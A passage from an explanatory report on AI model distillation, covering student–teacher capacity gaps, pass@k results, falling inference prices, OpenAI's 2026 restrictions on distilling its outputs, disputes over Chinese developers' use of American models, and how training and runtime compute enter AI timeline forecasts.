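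The training method can also keep a student from learning facts, even when the teacher is the same size. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used tables of random digits as artificial facts, because nobody can deduce a random entry. They taught some tables only to the teacher, then distilled the teacher into the student. With reverse KL, the usual loss for on-policy distillation, students averaged 13% on questions about those tables. Switching to forward KL raised the score from 11% to 54% for a 4B model and from 33% to 94% for a 2B model.

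Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a student that gives the right answer almost no probability receives almost no correction. Tang and Yang saw the same failure with 809 real questions about events in 2026. The teacher answered 85% correctly, but after on-policy distillation the student scored only 10%, slightly below its starting score.

### The capacity gap

A student may also fail hard problems because its teacher is too capable for it. The clearest evidence for this capacity gap comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which the Apple team paired ten teachers of increasing ability with students of five sizes. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew steadily as the teacher improved, and this mismatch eventually outweighed the benefit of a better teacher.

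The difference in size is not the cause in itself, because a small teacher with long training and a larger one with short training produced equally good students if their losses were the same. The point at which the student stops keeping up depends on a ratio:

teacher's loss / loss the student would reach without a teacher

When the ratio falls below a fitted constant, the student is a weaker learner than the teacher. Longer training lowers the second loss, so a small student can make use of a better teacher if it trains for longer. This is why the team describes the gap as one in learning capacity, which includes both whether the student has enough parameters to represent a good solution and how well training can find one.

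Those experiments used ordinary web text. Li and colleagues, who had noticed the shift towards words such as "wait", looked for a similar effect with reasoning. They fine-tuned models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems and averaged each model's scores over five mathematics tests. The first two columns show the scores of students taught by two 32-billion-parameter models, one that wrote long reasoning traces and one that wrote short solutions. The last two columns show the scores of students whose teachers differed in size.

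| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and the two smallest also did better with the small teacher. But a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size, probably because it already knew more of the material. Training the 3B student on a mix of one long trace to every four short solutions raised its score to 45.9, better than using either type alone.

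Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that this experiment did not measure whether distillation had helped. When they tested the students before distillation, most scored higher than they did afterward. The original comparison had also kept only the problems that both teachers could solve, which removed much of the stronger teacher's advantage.

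They then chose puzzles on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points, and used all of each teacher's correct solutions. Among the tasks where distillation worked, they saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of 11 when the teachers differed in size, but in only 2 of 10 when the teachers differed in reasoning length. When one teacher was far more capable than the other, its students were at least as good as the other's. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets.

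A developer can often work around the capacity gap by choosing another teacher, mixing in easier solutions or training for longer. DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned long reasoning well enough to beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. It trained on about 100 times as many examples as the students in the table, and its base model specialised in mathematics.

### Accuracy on one try and success in many

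Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Researchers use it to see which problems a model could solve at all, which a score on one try doesn't show. If a model's chance of solving a problem on one try is p, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Kim and colleagues use "accuracy" for success on one try and "capability" for success within many tries, and they show how one model can have higher accuracy but lower capability than another. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of solving each of two questions and a 0.3% chance of solving a third, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each of the three. Model A is more accurate, averaging 60% to B's 50%. But with 256 tries at each question, B is almost certain to solve all three, while A has only a 54% chance of solving the third.

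RL often makes a model more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL versions did better with a few tries, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its RL version. DeepSeek's 7B student, by contrast, could solve more problems than its base model even with many tries, so distillation had extended what it could do.

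Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer on about 23% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions it answered correctly, so guessing can't explain most of its success on those questions.

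Kim and colleagues looked for the cause by sampling 256 answers to each question from a 1.5B mathematics model before and after RL. On MATH500, RL raised accuracy from 60.6% to 74.2%, but pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%. The gains came mostly from questions the model could already solve fairly often. Of 18 questions it solved one to four times in 256 tries before RL, three went unsolved afterward. A question provides no training signal when every attempt fails, so the easier questions determine how the model changes, sometimes at the expense of the harder ones.

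The team then tried to teach a student a teacher's reasoning habits without adding new knowledge. They fine-tuned the base model on up to four of QwQ-32B's correct answers to each training question, using only questions the base model had solved at least once. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with enough tries the base model matched the student and then surpassed it. By contrast, DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from the same base model, solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 tries, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512. The team concluded that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

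That conclusion may be too narrow. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples and the other on at most 30,000, and their AIME scores differ by four problems. Tang and Yang used artificial tasks that separate facts from skills, and also found that a student can gain a new ability without new facts. Their students knew a set of tables and could apply them one after another, but could not work out two branches of a calculation separately and then combine them. A teacher of the same size had learned to do this using the same tables. After on-policy distillation, the students solved 79% of problems whose structure neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with less than 1% when the teacher lacked the skill. With up to 32 tries per problem, they solved 88%.

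Distillation thus seems to extend a student's abilities when the teacher can supply a fact or method that the student couldn't have produced, but it doesn't always do so. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that the distilled student's lead over the original held or widened with more tries in some settings, but reversed in others.

RL can add abilities too, at least when the model uses tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), RL-trained models that could look things up increased their lead over the base model as the number of tries grew, mainly because they made better use of what they found. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better in two tries than its base model did in sixteen. For a 14B model without tools, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the familiar pattern, in which RL raised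 success on one try by 2.1 points but lowered success within 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%.

If this is right, distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Someone still has to fund the pre-training, RL or long searches for solutions that first produce those abilities.

### Rare skills, unfamiliar tasks and long projects

Skills that seldom come up may be the hardest for a small model to learn. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain this with a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features. Training keeps the features with the highest utility:

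utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the training data and has three features, which reduce the error by 4, 1 and 0.25. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which reduces the error by 5. Multiplying each reduction by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 3.6, 0.9 and 0.225 for the common task and 0.5 for the rare one. A model with room for two features learns the first two features of the common task and nothing about the rare one. The rare task's feature is learned only if the model has room for a third. The smaller model may make some progress each time it sees a rare example, but training on the common task overwrites it before the next rare example arrives.

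Huang and colleagues tested this by planting invented tasks in the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Grouping the same number of examples into bigger but less frequent batches made the tasks harder to learn, as the explanation predicts. Showing a task more often made it easier to learn, so a developer who knows in advance which rare skills will matter could teach them to a small student by including more examples. The experiments covered pre-training and stopped at 4 billion parameters, so applying their results to distilling larger models is an inference.

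Students also carry over only part of what they learn to unfamiliar tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes distilling judgement about which option to choose at decision points in long engineering tasks. The student's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 92.9% on the training questions and from 42.7% to 62.4% on questions from unseen tasks, a little under half the gain. On a score that combines answers to both orderings of the options, the student reached 47.9% on the unseen tasks, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

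A student can also inherit its teacher's narrowness. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher overfitted to its speciality produced a student that did very well on that speciality and much worse elsewhere. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distillation makes such weaknesses worse. For example, a distilled model may correctly compute 5 − 2 = 3 and still get 3 + 2 wrong.

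Small models also seemed weak at long projects that require tools, but the evidence changed quickly during 2026. DeepSeek's model card for the April version of V4-Flash, reproduced in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, rated the model's reasoning as comparable to V4-Pro's when it had more time to think. It placed Flash "slightly behind" on factual knowledge and the most complex tool-based work. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 74.2% on the software engineering test DeepSWE, up from 54.4% for V4-Flash and marginally above two leading commercial models, Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%).

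Distillation explains only part of the performance of models like these. V4-Flash's training also included fine-tuning and RL, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026). But the result shows that a model with a low running cost can still handle long software tasks.

### Students that surpass their teachers

A student can outperform its teacher. Training only on the teacher's correct answers can make the student more reliable than the teacher, and a student with several teachers can combine their skills, as NVIDIA's student did on command-line tasks. Some students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* also reached a lower loss than their teachers.

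A student can also bring abilities of its own. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that scored 38.9% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, learned from a smaller expert that scored 51.8%. Although the training covered only mathematics, the student's score rose to 56.5%, compared with 54.4% under ordinary on-policy distillation. The student was larger than its teacher, so the method makes a big model better without making it cheaper to run.

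For running costs, it is more useful to compare small models with the large ones of a year or two earlier. V4-Flash scored 89.9% on GPQA Diamond. R1, with nearly three times as many active parameters, had scored 71.5%, and GPT-4o 49.9%. DeepSeek's 14B student from January 2025 does about as much arithmetic per token as V4-Flash and scored 59.1%. However, V4-Flash has 20 times as many parameters in memory as the student, so its higher score requires more hardware.

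A given level of reasoning can therefore become cheaper even while students stay behind their current teachers, because next year's small model may outperform this year's large one. Factual knowledge is the exception. If Li's trend holds, a small model released in 2028 will store few more facts than one of the same size does today, and will have to retrieve the rest from an external source.

### What a narrow benchmark can hide

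Most of the evidence that students keep up with their teachers comes from mathematics, programming and science questions, but an employer who wants to replace a worker needs a model that can do the whole job. Suppose a student matches its teacher on 95% of the tasks in a job and fails the other 5%. Its average score is at most five points lower, but in a week with 50 tasks, the chance that none comes from that 5% is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Someone would have to step in almost every week. If the student failed only 1% of tasks, about 60% of weeks would pass without anyone stepping in.

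Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy between teacher and student. If the teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the student 99%, their scores on a test of single steps would be almost the same. Over 200 steps, with no chance to correct a mistake, the teacher would finish 37% of tasks and the student 13%. Models can correct some of their mistakes, but this narrows the gap only if the student has also learned to notice its own.

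Benchmarks tend to cover the common, checkable skills that developers train for. A small student's losses are likely to be in obscure facts, rare tasks and situations that nobody thought to include in the training data. A random sample of the work the student will be used for would be a better test than a mathematics competition, if it were large enough to include rare cases.

These losses matter less if a program or a colleague can spot them in time to send the affected tasks to the teacher model.

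## How fast prices fall, and how much distillation contributes

If the affordability argument is right, a capability should become cheap soon after it first appears. Price records mostly support this prediction for skills that a benchmark can measure. They give much less information about how much distillation contributed to falling prices, because chips, model designs and competition between sellers changed during the same years.

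### The price of a fixed benchmark score

The best-known measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It took the results of leading models on six benchmarks, chose milestones such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and followed the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that reached each milestone. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the rate was 40-fold a year, based on these models:

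| Release | Cheapest model so far | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, with nearly all of the fall in the first 14. The first and last prices alone give a rate of 27-fold a year, while Epoch's 40-fold comes from a trend line through all six prices. The score to match, GPT-4's, was also low, not far above guessing.

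The 900-fold rate is based on even less data. It seems to describe the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same test, which fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 seven months later. That is a 62-fold fall across four models, which becomes far larger when extended to a full year. Epoch warns that the fastest falls all came in the latest year of its data and may not last.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses Epoch's benchmark data, estimates that prices fall more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance. That is probably a safer figure for planning than 40-fold, because it depends less on a few dramatic price cuts.

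Someone who always buys the same class of model sees a much smaller fall. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Within a class, though, the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, which is a fall of roughly 47% and 36% a year, respectively. An economy model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2023, so buyers get much of the progress through better models rather than lower bills.

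### When the price per token misleads

All the record-low prices in Epoch AI's data belong to models that answer without a long reasoning trace. Epoch's headline result covers April 2023 to March 2025, when few cheap reasoning models existed. Price per token was a fair guide to the cost of an answer from the record-low models, but it is a poor guide for reasoning models, because a long trace can make an answer expensive even when the price per token is low.

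Token prices can also understate how much costs have fallen. In February 2026, Epoch compared two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 at low effort needed 5 million that December. OpenAI could therefore have charged eight times as much per output token for GPT-5.2 as for o4-mini without making the problem set more expensive to run.

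A better measure is the expected cost of a correct answer, which includes the cost of failed attempts. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder 2024 AIME. Two tests are too few to establish that the cost generally falls more slowly for harder problems, but if it does, the capabilities people worry about most will take longer to become cheap than the headline figures suggest.

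The best available performance can become more expensive even as last year's performance gets cheaper, and much of the progress on benchmarks came from running more expensive models. Some capabilities have no price history yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, so nobody can yet measure how quickly work of that quality gets cheaper.

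### How long small and open models take to catch up

Another way to measure affordability is by how long it takes for a model that runs on cheap hardware to match the best model of an earlier date. Sellers' margins do not affect this measure, because it depends on what a model needs to run rather than on its price.

Epoch made this comparison in 2025 using general benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. According to a copy of the results kept by Longterm Wiki, a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For the newest generation of cards, which can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters, the chart shows a lag of seven months. Epoch had earlier estimated that open models of any size trailed the best models by 5 to 22 months.

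The real lag is probably longer. Epoch notes that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, and small models also store fewer facts.

In 2026, the gap closed on at least one demanding test, DeepSWE, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than two leading commercial models. V4.1-Flash is cheap to run in a data centre, but its predecessor was far too large for a gaming card. So "cheap" can mean a low price per task from a large provider or a low price for the whole machine, and a capability can become cheap in the first sense well before the second.

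### o3's score on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy and that language models found very hard. OpenAI's o3 did well on it in December 2024, at great expense, in two configurations that differed in how much compute they used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported scores of 75.7% and 87.5%, and recorded the costs as a first measure of efficiency. Later models make it possible to follow the price of the lower score:

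| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, more compute | 87.5% | about $34,000 (estimate) |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, less compute | 75.7% | about $200 (estimate) |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | not given |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 72.8% | $0.67 |

Data Phoenix's $200 estimate is based on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. The more expensive configuration used about 172 times as many resources, which gives the $34,000 estimate. The Decoder reported the scores of the released o3, and Aigazine reported those of GPT-5.1. On these figures, the cost of solving roughly three quarters of the puzzles fell about 300-fold in eleven months.

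The starting price is the least certain part of this history. ARC Prize accepted the cheaper o3 run under a rule that limited spending to $10,000. For a test with at least 100 puzzles, that limit implies a price of less than $100 per puzzle, which would make the fall less than 150-fold. That would still be faster than most of the rates Epoch measured.

For most of that year, nobody could buy the capability. The o3 that OpenAI released was a different version from the preview and scored more than 20 points lower. A forecast that assumed prices would fall steadily after the demonstration would have been correct for November 2025 but not for April.

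The preview's skill was also narrower than its score suggested. When ARC Prize released a second set of puzzles in March 2025, which people could still solve, Data Phoenix reported an estimated score of 4% for o3. The company Poetiq later reached 75% on that set with GPT-5.2, using prompts and code adapted for it. The Decoder noted an objection that the approach may not transfer to real problems. Some of the fall in price on a famous test comes from people working on that test, so a business with an unfamiliar task shouldn't expect the same fall. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots scores against cost per task, which should make later price changes easier to follow.

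OpenAI has not disclosed how much of GPT-5.1's ability came from the outputs of o3 or any other model. The price history fits the affordability argument, but it would look the same if distillation had contributed almost nothing.

### Why distillation's share is hard to isolate

The price of an answer is the number of operations it takes, times the cost of each operation, times the seller's markup. Suppose that a price falls 100-fold because four things change at once:

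| Change | Effect on price |
|---|---|
| The new model has a quarter of the active parameters | 4-fold |
| It writes a fifth as many tokens | 5-fold |
| Chips halve the cost of an operation | 2-fold |
| The seller reduces its markup | 2.5-fold |

Distillation could be responsible for the first two reductions, in active parameters and in tokens, which together make a 20-fold fall. But a mixture-of-experts design also reduces active parameters, and RL with a length penalty also reduces tokens. Better training data could help with both. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell whether distillation contributed all of that 20-fold fall or none of it.

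The effect of better hardware on prices can be partly separated from other causes. In November 2026, Epoch reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work, because memory and the links between chips had also improved. These figures measure capacity rather than prices, but they show that running costs can fall noticeably even if models stay the same.

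*The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the effect of better models on prices. It uses only open models, where competition between hosts keeps margins low, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. It estimates that the models themselves improve about 3-fold a year. That figure includes distillation along with every other advance in design, data and training. If the estimate is right, distillation's average contribution can't be much more than 3-fold a year and is probably well below it.

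Changes in profit margins affect price trends most over short periods. OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna, for example, was at least partly a business decision, so its date doesn't reliably show when a technical breakthrough occurred.

Better data would also not solve the problem of dividing credit between distillation and the training it depends on. DeepSeek's students needed both R1's reinforcement learning and the distillation that passed on the result. They would have been much worse if either had been missing, so nearly all of their improvement could be credited to either one. It makes more sense to ask how much a capability would cost today if nobody had distilled anything. The Qwen team's comparison of RL with distillation partly answers this for small models, but no comparable experiment exists for a leading commercial model.

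Even a controlled comparison can overstate how much the teacher contributes. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a paper from the AI company CTGT, reports that a financial reasoning model trained on its own outputs scored the same as one trained on the outputs of a more advanced Chinese model. In that field, selecting and practising good answers seems to have mattered more than having a strong teacher. CTGT also reports that its version of OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B scored 83.6% on a finance test, against 81.9% for Kimi K3, and cost 160 times less per query. But gpt-oss-120B was cheap to run before CTGT trained it, so only part of that saving can come from the training.

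A developer could largely determine how much distillation contributes to falling prices by training the same small model twice, with and without a teacher's outputs, at equal total compute. That total would have to include the teacher's inference for the distilled version and any extra RL for the other. The developer would also have to publish each version's scores, tokens per answer and serving cost. Records of where training data came from would help with existing models. The prices that competing hosts charge for open models are also useful, because a host can't keep a large margin for long when anyone can serve the same model.

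### Who can use a teacher's outputs

The affordability argument also assumes that someone with access to the expensive model's outputs will use them to train a cheaper one. The developer can always do this, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers distil their own models into smaller or more specialised versions. Some, including OpenAI, also sell distillation tools to business customers, according to CNAS.

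Outsiders can learn from everything an open model produces, but they can use only what a closed model's provider shows them, and only as its terms allow. OpenAI shows summaries of its models' reasoning but hides the exact traces.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, tested what the hidden part is worth. "Adversarial distillation" is the company's term for training on another developer's outputs without permission. OpenAI had a model of its Astra class carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity work. It then trained two copies of the same student, one on the reasoning summaries that users can see and one on the exact traces, and gave both a light round of RL. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores on two cybersecurity tests:

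| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before RL, largest token budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after RL, largest token budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after RL, small token budget | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL, largest token budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL, largest token budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

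At the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on the exact traces did clearly better on both tests. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. Training on the exact traces may have taught the first student to reason at length, which helps only when it has enough tokens. That would fit the results of Griot and colleagues, whose student lost little accuracy when it trained on shortened traces. Losing access to the exact traces may therefore matter less to someone who wants a cheap model than OpenAI's headline result implies. The comparison with Griot and colleagues is imperfect, because they had the full traces and shortened them specifically for teaching.

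RL also made up for much of what the summaries lacked. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, more than twice the score of the student trained on exact traces without RL. An outsider with enough compute could presumably do the same, but at a higher cost than for a developer that has the traces. OpenAI has an interest in showing that traces need protection. It tested only one student with one training procedure, and plans to try others.

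### The restrictions of 2026

OpenAI's new *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on the day it published that study. They forbid using OpenAI's models or their outputs to build a substitute for those models. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban covers writing training data and tasks, grading or ranking answers, and selecting data. It applies even to people who do this for someone else and train no model themselves. Companies need advance approval to resell direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to build the models into their own apps.

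OpenAI also strengthened its technical protections. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to obtain hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. In October, Anthropic said that its own measures had cut the reasoning lost through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100 or more.

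Ordinary developers bear some of the burden. If a program replaces old messages with a summary or changes earlier settings, OpenAI's newer models discard the reasoning that came after the change and must redo it. That uses more tokens, takes longer and can lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening conversations, which avoids the problem. Anthropic says its rate of wrongly blocked requests is below 0.1%, but it charges for blocked requests.

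### Chinese developers and American models

Much of the pressure for these restrictions comes from a dispute about China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cite Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of similar conduct in September.

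Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team pays for one expensive query and uses the answer many times.

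These documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it achieves. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) notes that the review was not a survey and can't show what share of Chinese firms use American outputs. A US official told Reuters anonymously that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations, who also spoke anonymously, disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as well. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, in a remark quoted by Just Security.

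The reported volume of exchanges doesn't settle the matter either. Sixteen million is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, so it could teach a model a great deal. But if each exchange were as long as one of DeepSeek's examples, the total would be about 85 billion tokens, or 0.6% of what DeepSeek-V3-Base read in pre-training. A developer that relies on outputs from American models still has to build a strong base model, and it needs chips to train on what it collects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, says a student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its makers obtain and partly on their compute. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* makes a similar point in support of export controls on chips.

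The anonymous insiders' view seems closer to the evidence. R1-Zero learned to reason at length without a teacher model's traces, and V4-Flash is cheap to run largely because of its design. Distillation from American models may well have saved Chinese developers months on particular skills, but no public evidence shows that it explains most of their progress.

### What restrictions do to prices

OpenAI and Anthropic can still distil their own models, so their cost of running a given capability should keep falling as before. Restrictions affect whether anyone else can offer the same capability, and therefore how much of the saving reaches customers. Axios cited competition from cheaper Chinese models as one reason for OpenAI's price cuts in 2026. A company with weaker rivals could cut its costs tenfold by distilling a model but lower its prices by much less.

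Open models limit how far this can go. Anyone shut out of the closed models can still distill from DeepSeek-V4-Pro or its successors, although that teacher would be some months behind the best. If the price of a fixed capability falls 10-fold a year, a six-month delay makes it about three times as expensive at any given date as it would otherwise have been. If the price falls 5-fold a year, the same delay makes it a little over twice as expensive. Buyers would notice the difference, but the price would still be falling quickly.

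The delay could be longer if the open models depend on American outputs, because restrictions would then weaken the teacher models that everyone else uses, including small companies and universities that have never collected outputs improperly. If the insiders who spoke to Reuters are right, the effect would be modest.

How well the restrictions work is also uncertain. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has argued that technology can help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic continue to press the US government to act. Even when the reasoning traces are hidden, student models can learn a good deal from the answers and summaries that remain visible, especially if they are then trained with RL.

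The restrictions seem more likely to change who profits from falling costs than to stop costs from falling. Over the next year, researchers could test this by checking whether open models drop further behind the frontier than the 5 to 22 months Epoch measured. But the result will be hard to interpret because the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same week that OpenAI's rules took effect.

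## Training and runtime budgets in timeline models

Many forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work depend on how much compute is needed to train a capable enough system and how much is needed to run it. The training compute determines when the system could first exist, and the runtime compute determines how many copies its owner can afford and whether they cost less than the people they would replace. Distillation adds a little to the training budget and can greatly reduce the runtime budget, so a forecast that treats the two budgets as independent can get the date of affordable AI wrong by years.

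### How forecasters use the two budgets

The earliest forecasts of this kind considered only the compute needed to run a system. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the US forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the number of operations a human brain performs per second and predicted when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040.

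Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" asked about training instead. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain and when a developer could afford it, with a median of 2050. Runtime compute enters as a step in the estimate, because a model that does more arithmetic per second takes more compute to train. But the calculation has no term that lets a developer make up for less training by running the model longer. Cotra also converted better methods into an equivalent amount of training compute, an idea that later forecasters kept:

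effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ if software has become ten times as efficient since the reference year.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, uses both budgets. It divides AI research into many tasks. Effective training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and runtime compute determines how much of that work it does. This work speeds up research, which raises software efficiency further. The model also lets extra runtime compute replace training compute, with one setting for how well it does so and another for the largest replacement allowed. The model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but according to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and software moves that prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

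Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar mechanism inside a model of the whole economy and simulates how much compute goes to training and how much to inference. Its median settings give human-level AI in 2034, although Epoch AI presents such results as conditional on the model's assumptions and not as its own forecast. Dividing chips between two jobs is different from exchanging one job for the other at constant performance, which requires an exchange rate. In a separate and much simpler model, Epoch AI includes one explicitly:

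output ∝ I × Tᶜ

Here T is the compute used to train the AI, I is the compute used to run all its copies, and c is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference that one OOM of training replaces. Epoch estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, doubling both budgets quadruples output, because the owner runs twice as many copies and each gets twice as much done. Epoch lists distillation as one way to use more training compute and less inference at the same performance.

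The AI Futures Project's model measures ability by effective training compute. The group extrapolates from trends, such as the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires. In this framework, gains from letting a model think for longer count as better software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", and note that their method of forecasting from company revenue ignores changes in the share of compute that goes to inference.

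### Substitution and conversion

These models can go wrong by confusing two different uses of inference. In substitution, someone runs a model longer instead of training it more. Let P(T, R) be the performance of a system that took T FLOP to train and uses R FLOP for each answer. The exchange rate s is the number that satisfies

P(T, R) = P(T / 10, R × 10ˢ)

If s = 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times as much inference to perform equally well. It needs this extra inference for every answer.

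In conversion, a developer runs one model in order to train another. Suppose that an existing model took T FLOP to train and reaches some level of performance at R₁ FLOP per answer. The developer uses G FLOP to generate training text with it and F FLOP to train a copy on that text. If the copy reaches the same performance at a lower cost, R₂, then

compute to produce the copy = T + G + F, and saving per answer = R₁ − R₂

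The developer spends G and F only once. G is spent on inference, but it belongs in the copy's training budget because the output is kept and used to train the copy. This use of the output is what converts inference compute into training compute, since the same chips can do the same arithmetic either way.

### How much training longer running can replace

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how training compute can replace search at runtime in programs that play Hex. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about 15 times less search, until there was almost no search left to remove. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute in AI more generally. They concluded that a typical technique saves about one order of magnitude of either in exchange for somewhat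 more than one order of magnitude of the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results.

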